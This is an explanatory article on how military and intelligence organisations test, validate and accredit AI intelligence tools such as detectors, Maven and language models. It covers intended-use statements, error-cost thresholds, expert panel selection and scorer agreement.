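# Expert vetting of AI intelligence tools across military services and intelligence disciplines

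## What AI intelligence tools do and what vetting means

Armed forces and intelligence agencies collect more images, intercepts and reports than their analysts can get through, and they increasingly use AI to cut the pile down. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery, according to the Washington think tank CSIS, in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

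An intelligence tool is software that uses AI to sort, interpret, combine or write up intelligence. Vetting means testing such a tool, judging the results, and approving, limiting or refusing its use. Experts do most of the judging. They are people whose working knowledge of a target, a sensor, a source or an operation qualifies them to say whether the output is right. Both an imagery analyst who has studied one country's missile forces for ten years and an artillery officer who has to act on the analyst's findings are experts in this sense.

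### The disciplines and the tools

Agencies divide intelligence into disciplines by its source. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, in *What is Intelligence?*, lists six for the United States:

- Signals intelligence comes from intercepts: communications between people, radar and other electronic emissions, and the data that foreign weapons transmit during tests.
- Imagery intelligence comes from pictures, whether a camera, a radar or an electro-optical sensor made them.
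- Geospatial intelligence joins imagery to maps and other location data to show activity on the earth's surface.
- Measurement and signature intelligence works from the physical traits of an object or event, and uses them to detect, locate and identify it.
- Human intelligence comes from people. Most of its collectors work openly, as military attachés and debriefers do.
- Open-source intelligence comes from public material such as broadcasts, newspapers, websites and commercial databases.

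All-source analysis combines the intelligence disciplines. The divisions between them matter for vetting because skill in one carries over poorly to another. Someone who reads radar images well may be unable to judge whether an informant's report is credible.

The simplest tools are detectors, which mark where objects of interest seem to be in an image or video. The best-known military detectors come from Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to find objects in surveillance footage. Its users see each detection as a yellow box on the screen. A classifier categorizes something already detected or collected, for example by identifying a vehicle's type or an intercept's language. Many products detect and classify in one pass.

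Other tools combine sources. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, puts many data feeds onto one shared map. The software company Palantir builds it for the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War), and NATO allies use it too. The version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen considerably. People use "Maven" for both the detectors and the platform that displays their output, which causes confusion because testing a detector does not test the platform.

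Language models summarise and draft text. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, described planned AI "coworkers" that would help to draft key judgments and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, the rules for sourcing, uncertainty and argument that assessments must meet. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that Ellis also disclosed the agency's first use of AI to generate an intelligence report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that no human took part in the writing, and that both the CIA and Britain's MI6 were using AI by 2024.

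An agent is a language model that can act in steps. It picks a search, runs it, reads the result and picks the next one. The Maven Smart System already includes a tool for building such assistants, and Major General Robert Kinney of the Defense Intelligence Agency expects analysts to build their own one day, according to AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future* (2026). Agents are harder to vet than summarisers. A reviewer can check a summary against its source documents, but an agent also selects which documents to open, so the reviewer may never see one that would have changed the answer.

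### From sensor to commander

Suppose a satellite photographs a vehicle beside a warehouse. AI may have helped aim the satellite, because one early goal of Project Maven was to "tip and cue" other systems, which means using one sensor's findings to decide where to point another. A detector then draws a box around the vehicle, and a classifier labels it a missile launcher. An analyst accepts or rejects the label. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a public demonstration in March 2026 in which a few mouse clicks turned an object on the screen into a formal detection and moved it into a workflow.

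The platform then shows the item alongside an intercept from the same district, and a language model summarizes a year of reports about the warehouse. Another function ranks the aircraft or missiles that could reach the vehicle by time, distance and fuel. A commander reads the result, decides, and follows the effects through more sensor feeds, which detectors may also be labelling. AI output can enter at every step of the intelligence cycle, which the U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* lists as planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation.

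Errors become harder to recognize as they pass from one step to the next. A yellow box is plainly a machine's guess, but a sentence in a briefing that places a launcher at the warehouse reads like a finding. Errors also accumulate. If five AI steps are each right 95 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right only about 77 percent of the time (0.95^5). This figure is only an illustration, because people catch some mistakes between steps and one error can lead to another, as when a wrong label at the start makes a stray intercept look like confirmation.

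American commanders answer that a person always makes the final decision, as Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command promised in a March 2026 statement that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) quote in *Beyond Targeting*. The doubts are mostly about the earlier steps. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Project Maven, argues that the process now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check, as GZERO Media (2026) reports. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects more fundamentally that when an output rests on thousands of data points, no reviewer can sift through them to see whether it is wrong. CSIS, by contrast, holds that the Maven Smart System speeds up targeting without loss of analytical rigour. Its evidence concerns speed and staffing, chiefly an Army exercise series in which about 20 people matched a targeting cell that had needed more than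 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. That evidence does not show whether their judgements were as sound, which vetting has to establish.

### The scale of use in 2026

Central Command struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran between 28 February and 6 April 2026, according to its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). That is about 340 a day over 38 days. About 4,000 were dynamic targets, which forces engage in real time, according to General Dan Caine's figures in Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026).

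The pace was uneven. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) puts the count at more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours, which leaves a little over 300 a day after the first day. At the conference AFCEA covered, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said "more than 1,000 a day", then restated it as 13,000 in 38 days. Only the restatement fits the total. Stanley compared this with the 13 or 14 targets a day that Army training expects of one fire support cell. The comparison is loose because it sets a single cell against a whole theatre command.

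None of these counts shows how many targets were first detected by AI. Accounts of the first day differ. CSIS says Maven helped with the strikes, while the defence-policy publication War on the Rocks says Central Command used a language model to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that AI was not running the war.

Capacity is easier to document. Manson puts it at around 1,000 targets a day before the system included language models and 5,000 after. Intelligence officials have also set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. At that rate, each person in a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds per decision. A bad decision can lead to a strike like the one that hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab.

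The number of users has also grown, from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including the reserves. Officials say the system processes about six million pages of text a day, and *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Defense One, 2026) reports that the department is extending it to logistics, supply chains and budgets. A tool that experts evaluated in one setting is therefore soon used in others, by people who took no part in evaluating it.

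### Four separate passes

A tool described as "approved" may have passed any of several checks. The Department of Defense defines three of them in *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024). Verification determines whether a model matches its developer's description and specifications. Validation determines how accurately it represents the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended use". Accreditation is the official certification that the model is acceptable for a specific purpose. The department wrote these definitions for models and simulations, but many intelligence tools answer questions about the world without simulating it, so validating a tool here means showing that it serves its intended use.

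The fourth check is security authorisation, which American officials call an authority to operate. It certifies that a system is secure enough for a government network.

A hypothetical detector passes verification by finding 90 percent of armoured vehicles in clear daytime satellite images, as its contract requires. A brigade then wants to use it on drone video of vehicles under camouflage netting in winter. The contract test has almost no bearing on that use, so the brigade needs its own validation. If the detector does well enough in that validation to suggest where analysts should look, the responsible authority may accredit it for that purpose but not for nominating targets, where a false alarm could lead to deaths rather than waste a minute of an analyst's time.

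Security authorisation is separate from testing how well a tool works. A detector that is wrong half the time can still be secure, and an excellent one can go unused while it awaits authorisation, because a single authorisation can take 12 to 18 months, according to War on the Rocks. A tool can also miss its written specification and still do the job its users need.

Even "accreditation" varies in meaning. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's pilot accreditation scheme for geospatial-intelligence AI models evaluates how soundly a programme develops and tests its models (NGA, 2024). A unit that receives a model from an accredited programme has good reason to trust the makers' methods, but it still has to find out whether the model works with its own sensors and over its own terrain. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*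 (2024) sets separate rules for operational testing, which tries a system under realistic conditions.

### Why accuracy figures need experts

Accuracy is the share of a tool's answers that agree with an answer key. Engineers can compute it in seconds once they have the key, but somebody has to write the key, and in intelligence the right answer is often disputed. Identifying a long vehicle under a tarpaulin as a launcher or a crane may depend on its axle spacing, on who parks at that depot, or on a habit of the unit that owns it. The best available record of the right answer is called ground truth, and experts produce much of it.

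Experts also know which errors matter. Suppose two classifiers each label 1,000 vehicles and get 950 right. One calls 50 fuel trucks cargo trucks, and the other calls 50 buses missile launchers. Both are 95 percent accurate, but the second classifier's errors could lead to strikes on civilians. The most recent public test figures for Maven, from 2024, also give only overall accuracy. Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts in the same Army evaluations. Those figures predate the Iran campaign and later models, and War on the Rocks notes that nobody outside the programme can say how the comparison stands now. Even with newer figures, an expert would still have to judge how serious the errors were.

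The Department of Defense's rules for simulations already give the final say over validation to those who know the subject. The Defense Intelligence Agency is the final validation authority for how a simulation portrays foreign forces, and most other components of the department hold that role for their own forces. The department's Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment similarly separates measurement from judgement. It explains in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that a test yields measurements, while evaluation requires somebody to work out what those measurements imply beyond the test conditions.

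Written analysis may have no answer key. *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, said in November 2026 that automatic target recognition had proved its worth but that automated analysis "doesn't exist today", because analysis is partly an art. His view seems to conflict with the CIA's AI-generated report, but both can be true if a model can produce a document in the form of an assessment while specialists still dispute whether it does an analyst's work. Experts must decide whether it does, and fluent prose makes that harder to judge. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that such models create many convincing but wrong hypotheses, and that analysts may give them too much weight.

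### Fixed models and changing ones

A detector trained to find aircraft on runways does only that, and its makers can leave it unchanged while others test it. A general language model might summarise intercepts and draft a damage assessment on the same day, and its developer will probably replace it within months. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable available, within 30 days of release. A developer that releases a version every three months would release four to six during one slow security authorisation.

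Detectors also change, but less often. The National Academies, in *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), note that a model's training statistics hold in operation only if the training data resemble operating conditions. When conditions shift, developers retrain the model, and the new version needs evaluating again. Testers cannot safely assume that results for the old version apply to the new one, or even that results for one input apply to a similar input, because small changes in input can produce erratic changes in output. The Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment therefore wants testing to continue after a system reaches its users.

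The model that writes a tool's summaries can also be replaced for reasons unrelated to how well it works, and the analyst's map and menus could look the same afterward. According to CSIS, Anthropic's Claude powered the language functions of the Maven Smart System, including during the Iran campaign. In 2026, after a contract dispute, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which requires the department's vendors to remove Claude from the products they use in Pentagon work. President Donald Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic has challenged the label in court. By May the department had cleared eight vendors, up from one, for its most highly classified networks.

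## Stating the intended use and the errors that can be accepted

Before anyone tests an intelligence tool, someone has to write an intended-use statement that records who may use the tool, on what data, for which decision and under what conditions. Testers need this statement to choose test images and to know what score is good enough.

A hypothetical tool searches satellite images for mobile missile launchers, flags each one it finds and drafts a short report about it. Three groups want to use it: an imagery cell to show its analysts where to look, a force-assessment team to count the enemy's launchers, and a targeting cell to nominate targets for attack.

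In a test on images containing 100 launchers, the tool flags 90 of them, misses ten, and also flags ten fuel trucks. This should be acceptable to the imagery cell, because an analyst can dismiss a fuel truck in seconds. The counting team gets the right total, but only because the misses and false alarms cancel out. In a district with just as many fuel trucks but only 20 launchers, the tool would find 18 launchers, flag ten trucks and report 28 launchers, 40 percent too many. On the test images, one in ten of the targeting cell's nominations would be a fuel truck, perhaps driven by a civilian. The result therefore supports using the tool to prompt analysts, and to count launchers only where the mix of vehicles resembles the test images, but not to nominate targets.

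### Writing the statement

The British Ministry of Defence has something close to a public template. *The UK's AI Principles*, an online guide made with the ministry's research laboratory, reproduces a five-question primer for project teams. A team describes what it wants to achieve, including any human decisions the tool would replace, support or inform. It also explains why it is using AI and which alternatives it considered, whom the tool might affect, where and under what time pressure it will work, and how it might fail. The last answer covers both misuse and disuse (the effect of not having the tool).

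The ministry wrote the primer to identify ethical risks, but a statement for vetting has to be more exact about data and sensors. The imagery cell's version might look like this, with a testable claim beside each line.

| Line | What the imagery cell writes | Claim to test |
|---|---|---|
| User | Analysts qualified on missile forces | These analysts reject nearly all the false alarms |
| Decision | Whether to open an image and look | Alerts lead analysts to launchers they would otherwise find late or never |
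| Data | Images less than six hours old | The tool rejects older images |
| Sensor | Two named satellites, daylight cameras, near-vertical view | The detection rate holds for both cameras and across the permitted angles |
| Region | One border district in summer, with a list of the forces present | The rate holds in its towns, farmland and woods |
| Time available | Ten minutes from image to alert | Alerts arrive on time on the busiest day |
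| Forbidden uses | Counting forces, nominating targets | The software blocks alerts from the targeting queue |
| If the tool is absent | Analysts search a short list of priority sites by eye | Analysts can still cover that list during an outage |

The sensor line helps keep a statement of intended use from covering imagery unlike what the tool was trained on. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental detector trained on one sensor's oblique views of a single surface-to-surface missile. When the Air Force gave it another sensor's near-vertical views of several missiles, it was right about 25 percent of the time while 90 percent confident, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed, so the episode cannot show which change caused the poor performance. But a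 statement worded as "finds missiles in overhead imagery" would have covered both cases.

The intended region should be defined by the forces present as well as the terrain. In CSIS's *Help Wanted*, Carol Kuntz imagines a highly accurate algorithm that learned to find enemy tanks from data on Russian ones. The United States then enters an operation in which a coalition partner also drives Russian tanks. The algorithm still recognises the tanks as well as before, but Kuntz argues that nobody should use it there, because "Russian tank" no longer means "enemy tank". The launcher tool's statement should therefore list the forces present, including friendly ones, and should lapse when a new partner arrives with similar vehicles.

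American agencies can no longer rely on a supplier's terms of service to list forbidden uses. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, according to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The unit or its headquarters therefore has to write the prohibitions itself and make sure they are followed.

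### From the statement to an assurance case

An assurance case consists of claims about a tool, the evidence for them, and the argument linking the two. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, regard the argument as the part most likely to fail unnoticed. A programme can have a clear claim and many test results but no reason to think that the tests resemble the operation. For example, if the launcher tool's evidence comes from summer images, adding more of them will not support a claim that the tool works in winter.

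The top-level claim combines the lines of the statement into one sentence. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is mainly about robots, recommends that this claim identify the version, the tasks, the operating domain, who holds authority over the system, and the criteria for acceptable risk. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses the term "constrained claim" for a claim that holds only for named data and users. For the imagery cell, the top-level claim could read: "Version 3 of the launcher tool helps qualified analysts find launchers in fresh daylight images of the border district from two named satellites, with no more than one false alarm for every launcher found." Each condition then gets its own claim, as in the table. The drafted report needs separate claims, for instance that every draft gives the image's date and calls the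 vehicle a possible launcher until an analyst confirms it.

These claims will rest partly on assumptions. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), written for a computer model of British airspace, records assumptions in the assurance case separately from the claims and the team's justifications. The imagery cell might assume that the enemy does not repaint its launchers or park them under roofs. If the cell writes this down, an analyst who sees a repainted launcher will know which claim to re-examine.

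A claim also has to be testable with the resources available. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes requirements that are testable in principle from those for which a workable test programme exists. The claim "Finds launchers under camouflage netting in snow" is testable in principle, but if the agency has only six such images, the cell should drop the claim or collect more images.

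Testers must also test the tool outside its stated conditions. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires a demonstration that a system behaves safely on inputs from outside its approved operating domain, and lists enemy action as one likely reason for leaving that domain. For the launcher tool, this means testing it on night images and radar images and checking that it returns no answer.

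### Putting a price on each error

How good is good enough depends on what each kind of error costs. A false alarm leads someone to act on a vehicle that is not a launcher, and a miss leaves a real launcher alone. Let p be the probability that a given vehicle is a launcher, and count correct decisions as free. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C(miss). Acting is cheaper when

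p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

The threshold depends only on how much worse one error is than the other. If a miss is 20 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5 percent. If a false alarm is 20 times worse, it is 20/21, or about 95 percent. The launcher tool's alerts were right 90 percent of the time, which at these ratios is far above the threshold for a prompt but below the threshold for a nomination.

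Published results show the same split. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, searched about 90,000 square kilometres of south-east China, which has 16 known sites. Their site detector alone found all 16 but also raised 338 false alarms. They then trained further detectors on the parts of a site, such as launch pads and launcher vehicles, and combined the results. One combination kept all 16 sites with 39 false alarms, and a stricter one kept 15 sites with 11 false alarms. The table scores each list, giving the less serious kind of error a weight of 1 and the more serious kind a weight of 20.

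| List acted on | Sites found | False alarms | Cost if a miss is 20 times worse | Cost if a false alarm is 20 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site detector alone | 16 | 338 | 338 | 6,760 |
| Combination that keeps every site | 16 | 39 | 39 | 780 |
| Stricter combination | 15 | 11 | 31 | 221 |
| No list | 0 | 0 | 320 | 16 |

When misses are more harmful than false alarms, both combinations are far better than having no list. The detector alone is slightly worse than no list, because only 4.5 percent of its flags are right, just under the threshold. Every list, including the stricter one, is worse than no list when false alarms are the more harmful error. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, since the two combinations were among the best of more than 200 that the researchers tried on the same 16 sites, and 16 is a small sample.

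Counting a miss as 20 times worse than a false alarm also gives misses too little weight when the tool is used for prompting. In an earlier search of the same area, people checked about 2,100 candidates in 42 minutes, or 1.2 seconds each. At that pace, they would dismiss the 338 false alarms in less than seven minutes, and few commanders would accept missing a missile site to save that time. Once a miss counts as more than 28 times worse than a false alarm, the combination that keeps all 16 sites has the lowest weighted total of errors.

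The rule treats every false alarm as equally harmful, which is a weakness here. Cannaday and colleagues warn that large numbers of errors tire reviewers and turn them against the tool, so the thousandth false alarm may do more harm than the first.

The targeting cell might reply that it would nominate only alerts to which the tool assigns at least 95 percent confidence. This is a sensible use of the rule, which applies to each alert separately, but it depends on the tool's confidence being accurate. Simpson's detector would have passed an 85 percent threshold even though it was wrong three times in four.

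### Who sets the costs

Testers can estimate p, but setting the costs means judging harm to other people, and neither the vendor nor the test team has the standing to do that. Richard and colleagues leave the decision about what is acceptable to the authority that decides whether to field the system. That authority is normally outside the test organisation.

In Britain the level of that authority depends on the risk. According to *The UK's AI Principles*, teams or business units manage minor and moderate risks, a defence-wide body oversees major ones, and critical ones go to ministers or senior defence officials. Uses with physical effects, such as strikes, receive extra scrutiny. An imagery cell's leader could therefore probably decide how much weight to give a false alarm that wastes an analyst's glance, but someone much more senior would have to decide how much to give a wrong target nomination.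 Kuntz proposes a stricter rule for the United States, under which targeting algorithms would need explicit approval in the rules of engagement that the secretary of defense approves for each operation. Her proposal is attractive partly because somebody would have to ask about the partner's Russian tanks every time.

Official rules seldom set a numerical threshold for acceptable error. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) examined 37 British and EU documents on assurance, chiefly for public services, and found that they expect testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) works through a targeting scenario and finds that the Pentagon's core software-acquisition documents contain little about acceptance criteria for tools whose output varies, although separate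 guidance from the department's AI office fills much of the gap. In practice, whoever signs the intended-use statement often chooses the threshold and should record the reasons for that choice.

The cost rule cannot override legal duties. *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a Cipher Brief article by a former chief AI officer of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, calls the principles of distinction, proportionality and military necessity absolute. A commander who declared missed launchers catastrophic could push the rule's threshold down to 5 percent, even for strikes. But distinction confines attacks to military objectives, so the harm from missing a launcher cannot make a bus a lawful target. Proportionality does weigh civilian harm against military advantage, but separately for each attack, so correct alerts elsewhere cannot offset a wrong one. The cost rule can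 still be used to decide which alerts deserve an analyst's time or another satellite pass.

The same author uses the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as the standard for testing. The department will soon update that directive, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), so the meaning of a statement that only cites the directive could change even if its text stays the same.

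Services can reasonably disagree about how bad each error is. An air-defence battery within range of the launchers suffers from every miss, and might call a miss 20 times worse than a false alarm. A strike squadron that would fly into defended airspace to hit a fuel truck might call a false alarm five times worse than a miss, which puts its threshold at 83 percent. An alert with a 60 percent chance of being right should then send the battery to a new position and leave the squadron on the ground. Moving a battery and bombing a vehicle are different acts, so they can have separate statements. But when both services feed one target list, a joint commander has to choose between their judgments. The services have authority to validate simulations of their own forces, and an older edition of the Department of Defense instruction also told them to be responsive to one another. That authority is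 little help here, because validation can settle what a battery is able to do but not how much its loss would matter.

Differing national policies complicate vetting in coalitions. Richard and colleagues point out that when an ally's system joins a shared network, it comes with its own rules of engagement and chain of authorisation, so the list of what testers certified is immediately out of date. British forces that adopt another country's AI must confirm for themselves that it meets British policy, because an ally's approval does not carry over automatically.

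### Choosing the comparison

Evaluators can compare a tool with current human practice, another tool or a fixed minimum standard. Where AI replaces people or older technology, the Ministry of Defence allows a team to argue that the risk is no greater than before. It also accepts that some systems can tolerate a share of wrong outputs if the overall outcome is acceptable.

The human figure has to come from the same conditions as the tool's. Maven scored 60 percent overall against the analysts' 84 percent, but Military Times reports that Maven fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Analysts also see less through cloud, so a unit that expects cloud needs the analysts' score in those conditions. The number of errors also depends on volume. If analysts nominate 20 targets a day and get 5 percent wrong, they make one error a day, while a tool with the same error rate that nominates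 1,000 makes 50.

A tool used for prompting is often best compared with no search at all. The machine-assisted search of south-east China was 81 times faster than an unaided one, which implies that an unaided search would take about 57 hours per pass. Few units could spare that time every week, so even a mediocre tool would add something. Comparing one tool with another is useful when a new version arrives or two vendors compete, provided both are tested on the same images, but beating a poor tool does not show that the better one is good enough to nominate targets.

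Nomination calls for a fixed minimum, which should apply to the whole process that ends in a nomination, with the tool as one part of it. Analysts who are right 84 percent of the time would themselves fail a 95 percent minimum, but they do not have to nominate from a single look at a single image. They can wait for another pass or ask for an intercept.

### Tools with too many uses to list

The former NGA officer wants agencies to accredit models for specific use cases rather than give them blanket approval. General models would coordinate the work, and narrower, separately tested functions would carry it out. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Luke Cropsey of the US Air Force gives a practical reason for keeping uses narrow: operators still have a fair intuition of what the results should look like and can second-guess the machine.

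The objection to stating an intended use is that general models are not built for one. The language model that drafts the launcher tool's reports could also translate an intercept or propose a plan of attack, and users will find uses that no statement covers. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) describe vendors' demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, generates courses of action and sends commands to uncrewed vehicles. They expect operators to use such systems for tasks that nobody has tested. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for frontier models to reach national security staff "without delay", but also for chosen technologies to suit their intended use.

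The objection is right about broad claims. After reviewing 240 documented testing practices, Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support sweeping assurances about how AI agents behave as whole systems. They argue that mature methods can support narrower claims if testers confine the system to a stated role and context. The statement then has to list only the uses that are allowed, not everything the model could do, and any other use is unapproved until someone tests it.

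The idea comes partly from automated driving, where developers declare the weather, roads and speeds a car can handle. Richard and colleagues concede that a battlefield is harder to describe in advance and that an enemy will try to push the system into conditions the description doesn't cover. They also ran no trials and inferred much of their case from the literature. Still, some boundaries are easy to enforce in software. The software can limit the launcher tool's language model to the detector's output and the image's date and location, and deny it access to the targeting queue. If the force-assessment team wants the tool to count launchers, they need a second statement and a new test.

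## Choosing the experts and checking that their judgements agree

The launcher tool's intended-use statement has eight lines, and no one person can judge the evidence for all of them. An imagery analyst can tell a launcher from a fuel truck, but probably can't tell whether the software keeps alerts out of the targeting queue. The unit therefore needs a panel, and it needs to know how far the panel's members agree, because a score means little if two competent analysts would have written different answer keys.

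### Building a coverage table

A coverage table lists the claims that need testing down one side and the candidate experts, with their service, discipline and role, across the top. Each cell explains why that expert can judge that claim by giving the relevant target, sensor or operation they have worked on and when they last did so. A tick alone would not show, for example, that a missile specialist changed assignments in 2021 and may never have seen the newest launcher.

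The panel below could judge all three proposed uses of the launcher tool. It includes an operator from each service that would act on the alerts.

| Expert | Can judge | Likely blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Imagery analyst | Whether the object is a launcher, a decoy or a fuel truck | Launchers that stay under a roof |
| Signals analyst | Whether radio traffic fits a missile unit at that place | Units that keep radio silence |
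| All-source analyst | Whether the drafted report fits the other evidence | Two reports that both began with the same alert |
| Targeting officer | Whether an alert is precise and recent enough to support a nomination | Launchers that the tool missed, which never reach the targeting queue |
| Air-defence officer (army) | How much warning a battery needs | What false alarms cost other units |
| Strike planner (air force) | What an aircrew could confirm before attacking | What a missed launcher costs troops on the ground |
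| Lawyer | Whether the process leaves room for the checks that the law requires | Technical faults that nobody has explained in plain words |
| Tester | Whether the sample supports the claim | Which errors matter in an operation |
| Data scientist | Why the model fails and what its training data lacked | Whether the training labels were right to begin with |

The easiest gap to spot is a claim that nobody on the panel can judge. Nobody on this panel knows a coalition partner's vehicles, so the unit should add a liaison officer before the partner's forces arrive. A claim that only one expert can judge is also a gap, because there are no other scores to compare with that expert's. Most of the launcher tool's output concerns imagery, but the panel has only one imagery analyst and needs at least two more. Even three experts can agree and still be wrong if they all learned from the same recognition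 guide and would mistake the same crane for a launcher.

Some failures only become clear when two experts combine what they know. For example, an algorithm may miss targets under snow netting if its training images came from months when the enemy doesn't use it. Spotting this problem requires a data scientist who knows when the images were taken and an imagery analyst who knows when the netting goes up. Kuntz of CSIS proposes dashboards or decision trees to draw out and reconcile both kinds of knowledge before a force adopts an algorithm.

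Specialists can also miss correct answers. Breaking Defense reported that Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, warned of "conceptual blindness" in people who know one subject deeply. Mulchandani was arguing for AI, whose odd suggestions can push an analyst to look again. The same risk gives a panel reason to seek other evidence, perhaps from the signals analyst or the next satellite pass, before scoring a surprising alert as false.

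Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025) caution in *SPHERE*, a guide to evaluating human-AI systems, that domain experts may see a system differently from its intended users. Someone with ten years on missile forces may dismiss a fuel truck that a newcomer would report, so the imagery cell should also include one of its junior analysts. A vendor's published evaluation may involve neither experienced nor junior analysts. Ma and colleagues reviewed 13 language-processing papers with user evaluations, and only three of them involved domain experts.

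### Keeping the judgements independent

Nobody with a stake in the result should score the tool. This rules out the vendor's staff, the programme's managers and anyone who labelled the training images, though they can all answer the panel's questions. It may also rule out an analyst who expects the tool to take over their job. The data scientist is the hardest panel member to find, because much of the expertise in military AI is in industry. Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues reported this concentration of expertise in *Trusting AI* (2023), after two years of watching a US Army corps test AI for targeting.

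The panel for Project SABLE SPEAR, a Defense Intelligence Agency experiment, was capable but not independent. In 2019 a team of the agency's all-source analysts asked a Silicon Valley start-up to map the networks that distribute illicit fentanyl, using only open sources. The team borrowed two data scientists from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to interpret between analysts and engineers. It also told the company to cite its evidence as a finished intelligence report would, so that analysts could check each link. *Lessons from SABLE SPEAR* (Dudley, 2021), an article in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*, reports that four months later the company had identified 100 percent more companies engaged in illicit activity than the analysts had, 400 percent more people and 900 percent more activities.

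Those figures include any people the software named wrongly. Dudley, a division chief at the agency, writes that the analysts found some false positives and that their feedback helped to correct the algorithm, but gives no error rate. Suppose the analysts had known of 100 people and the software had named 500. If a fifth of those names were wrong, the software would have found 400 real traffickers and mislabelled 100 other people. The category is also uncertain, because Fortune (2024) describes the people as engaged in "illegal or suspicious" commerce, which is broader than Dudley's wording.

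The team that proposed the project also advised the vendor and validated the output, and Dudley accepted an agency award on its behalf. This doesn't make the team's judgements wrong, but a separate panel could have checked a random sample of the names without knowing whether each came from software or analysts. The error rate it found would have been more convincing than the project's own totals. SABLE SPEAR is good evidence that AI can find leads in open sources that analysts lack, but weak evidence about how many of those leads are right.

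The experts' knowledge may also not have covered every judgement the project needed. The project later ranked people by a "criminality index", which rose with the number of advertisements they posted and the number of laws they appeared to break. Dudley writes that the ranking set priorities for validation and arrest. An all-source analyst can confirm that someone posted 30 advertisements, but a drugs investigator is needed to judge whether that person is a bigger trafficker than someone who posted four.

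Once the organiser has a disinterested panel, each member should score privately before any discussion. This is especially important in a military panel because of rank. If a colonel says "launcher" first, a sergeant who noticed a fuel hose may keep quiet and give the same answer, and the organiser will count the colonel's judgement twice.

Scorers should also not know whether a person or a machine produced an item, since some people forgive a machine's mistakes and others look for them. For the launcher tool, the organiser can mix the tool's detections with analysts', draw every box in the same colour and remove the confidence figures. Drafted reports are harder to disguise because a language model's style may reveal the source. The organiser can check the disguise by asking scorers to guess each item's source after they finish. If half the items came from the machine, guesses that are right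 about half the time suggest that the disguise worked. If 80 percent are right, the scores may partly reflect the scorers' opinions of machines.

The final record should include dissent. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to describe the graders, how they graded, how far they agreed and any notable disagreement over what the results mean. Intelligence units could adopt all four. A useful dissent is specific enough to resolve later, such as "Image 47: the shadow is too short for a launcher. Check the next pass at low sun."

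For a rare subject, the unit may have to look to retired specialists, national laboratories or allied services. An alliance might have only two people who know a particular missile well, and one of them may have labelled the training images. The other can then score one set of images twice, several weeks apart and in a different order. This measures only whether that person is consistent, so the accreditation should record that the judgement rests on one expert.

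### Measuring agreement

Suppose two imagery analysts separately examine 200 images and say whether each contains a launcher.

| | Analyst B: launcher | Analyst B: no launcher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A: launcher | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Analyst A: no launcher | 15 | 150 | 165 |
| Total | 35 | 165 | 200 |

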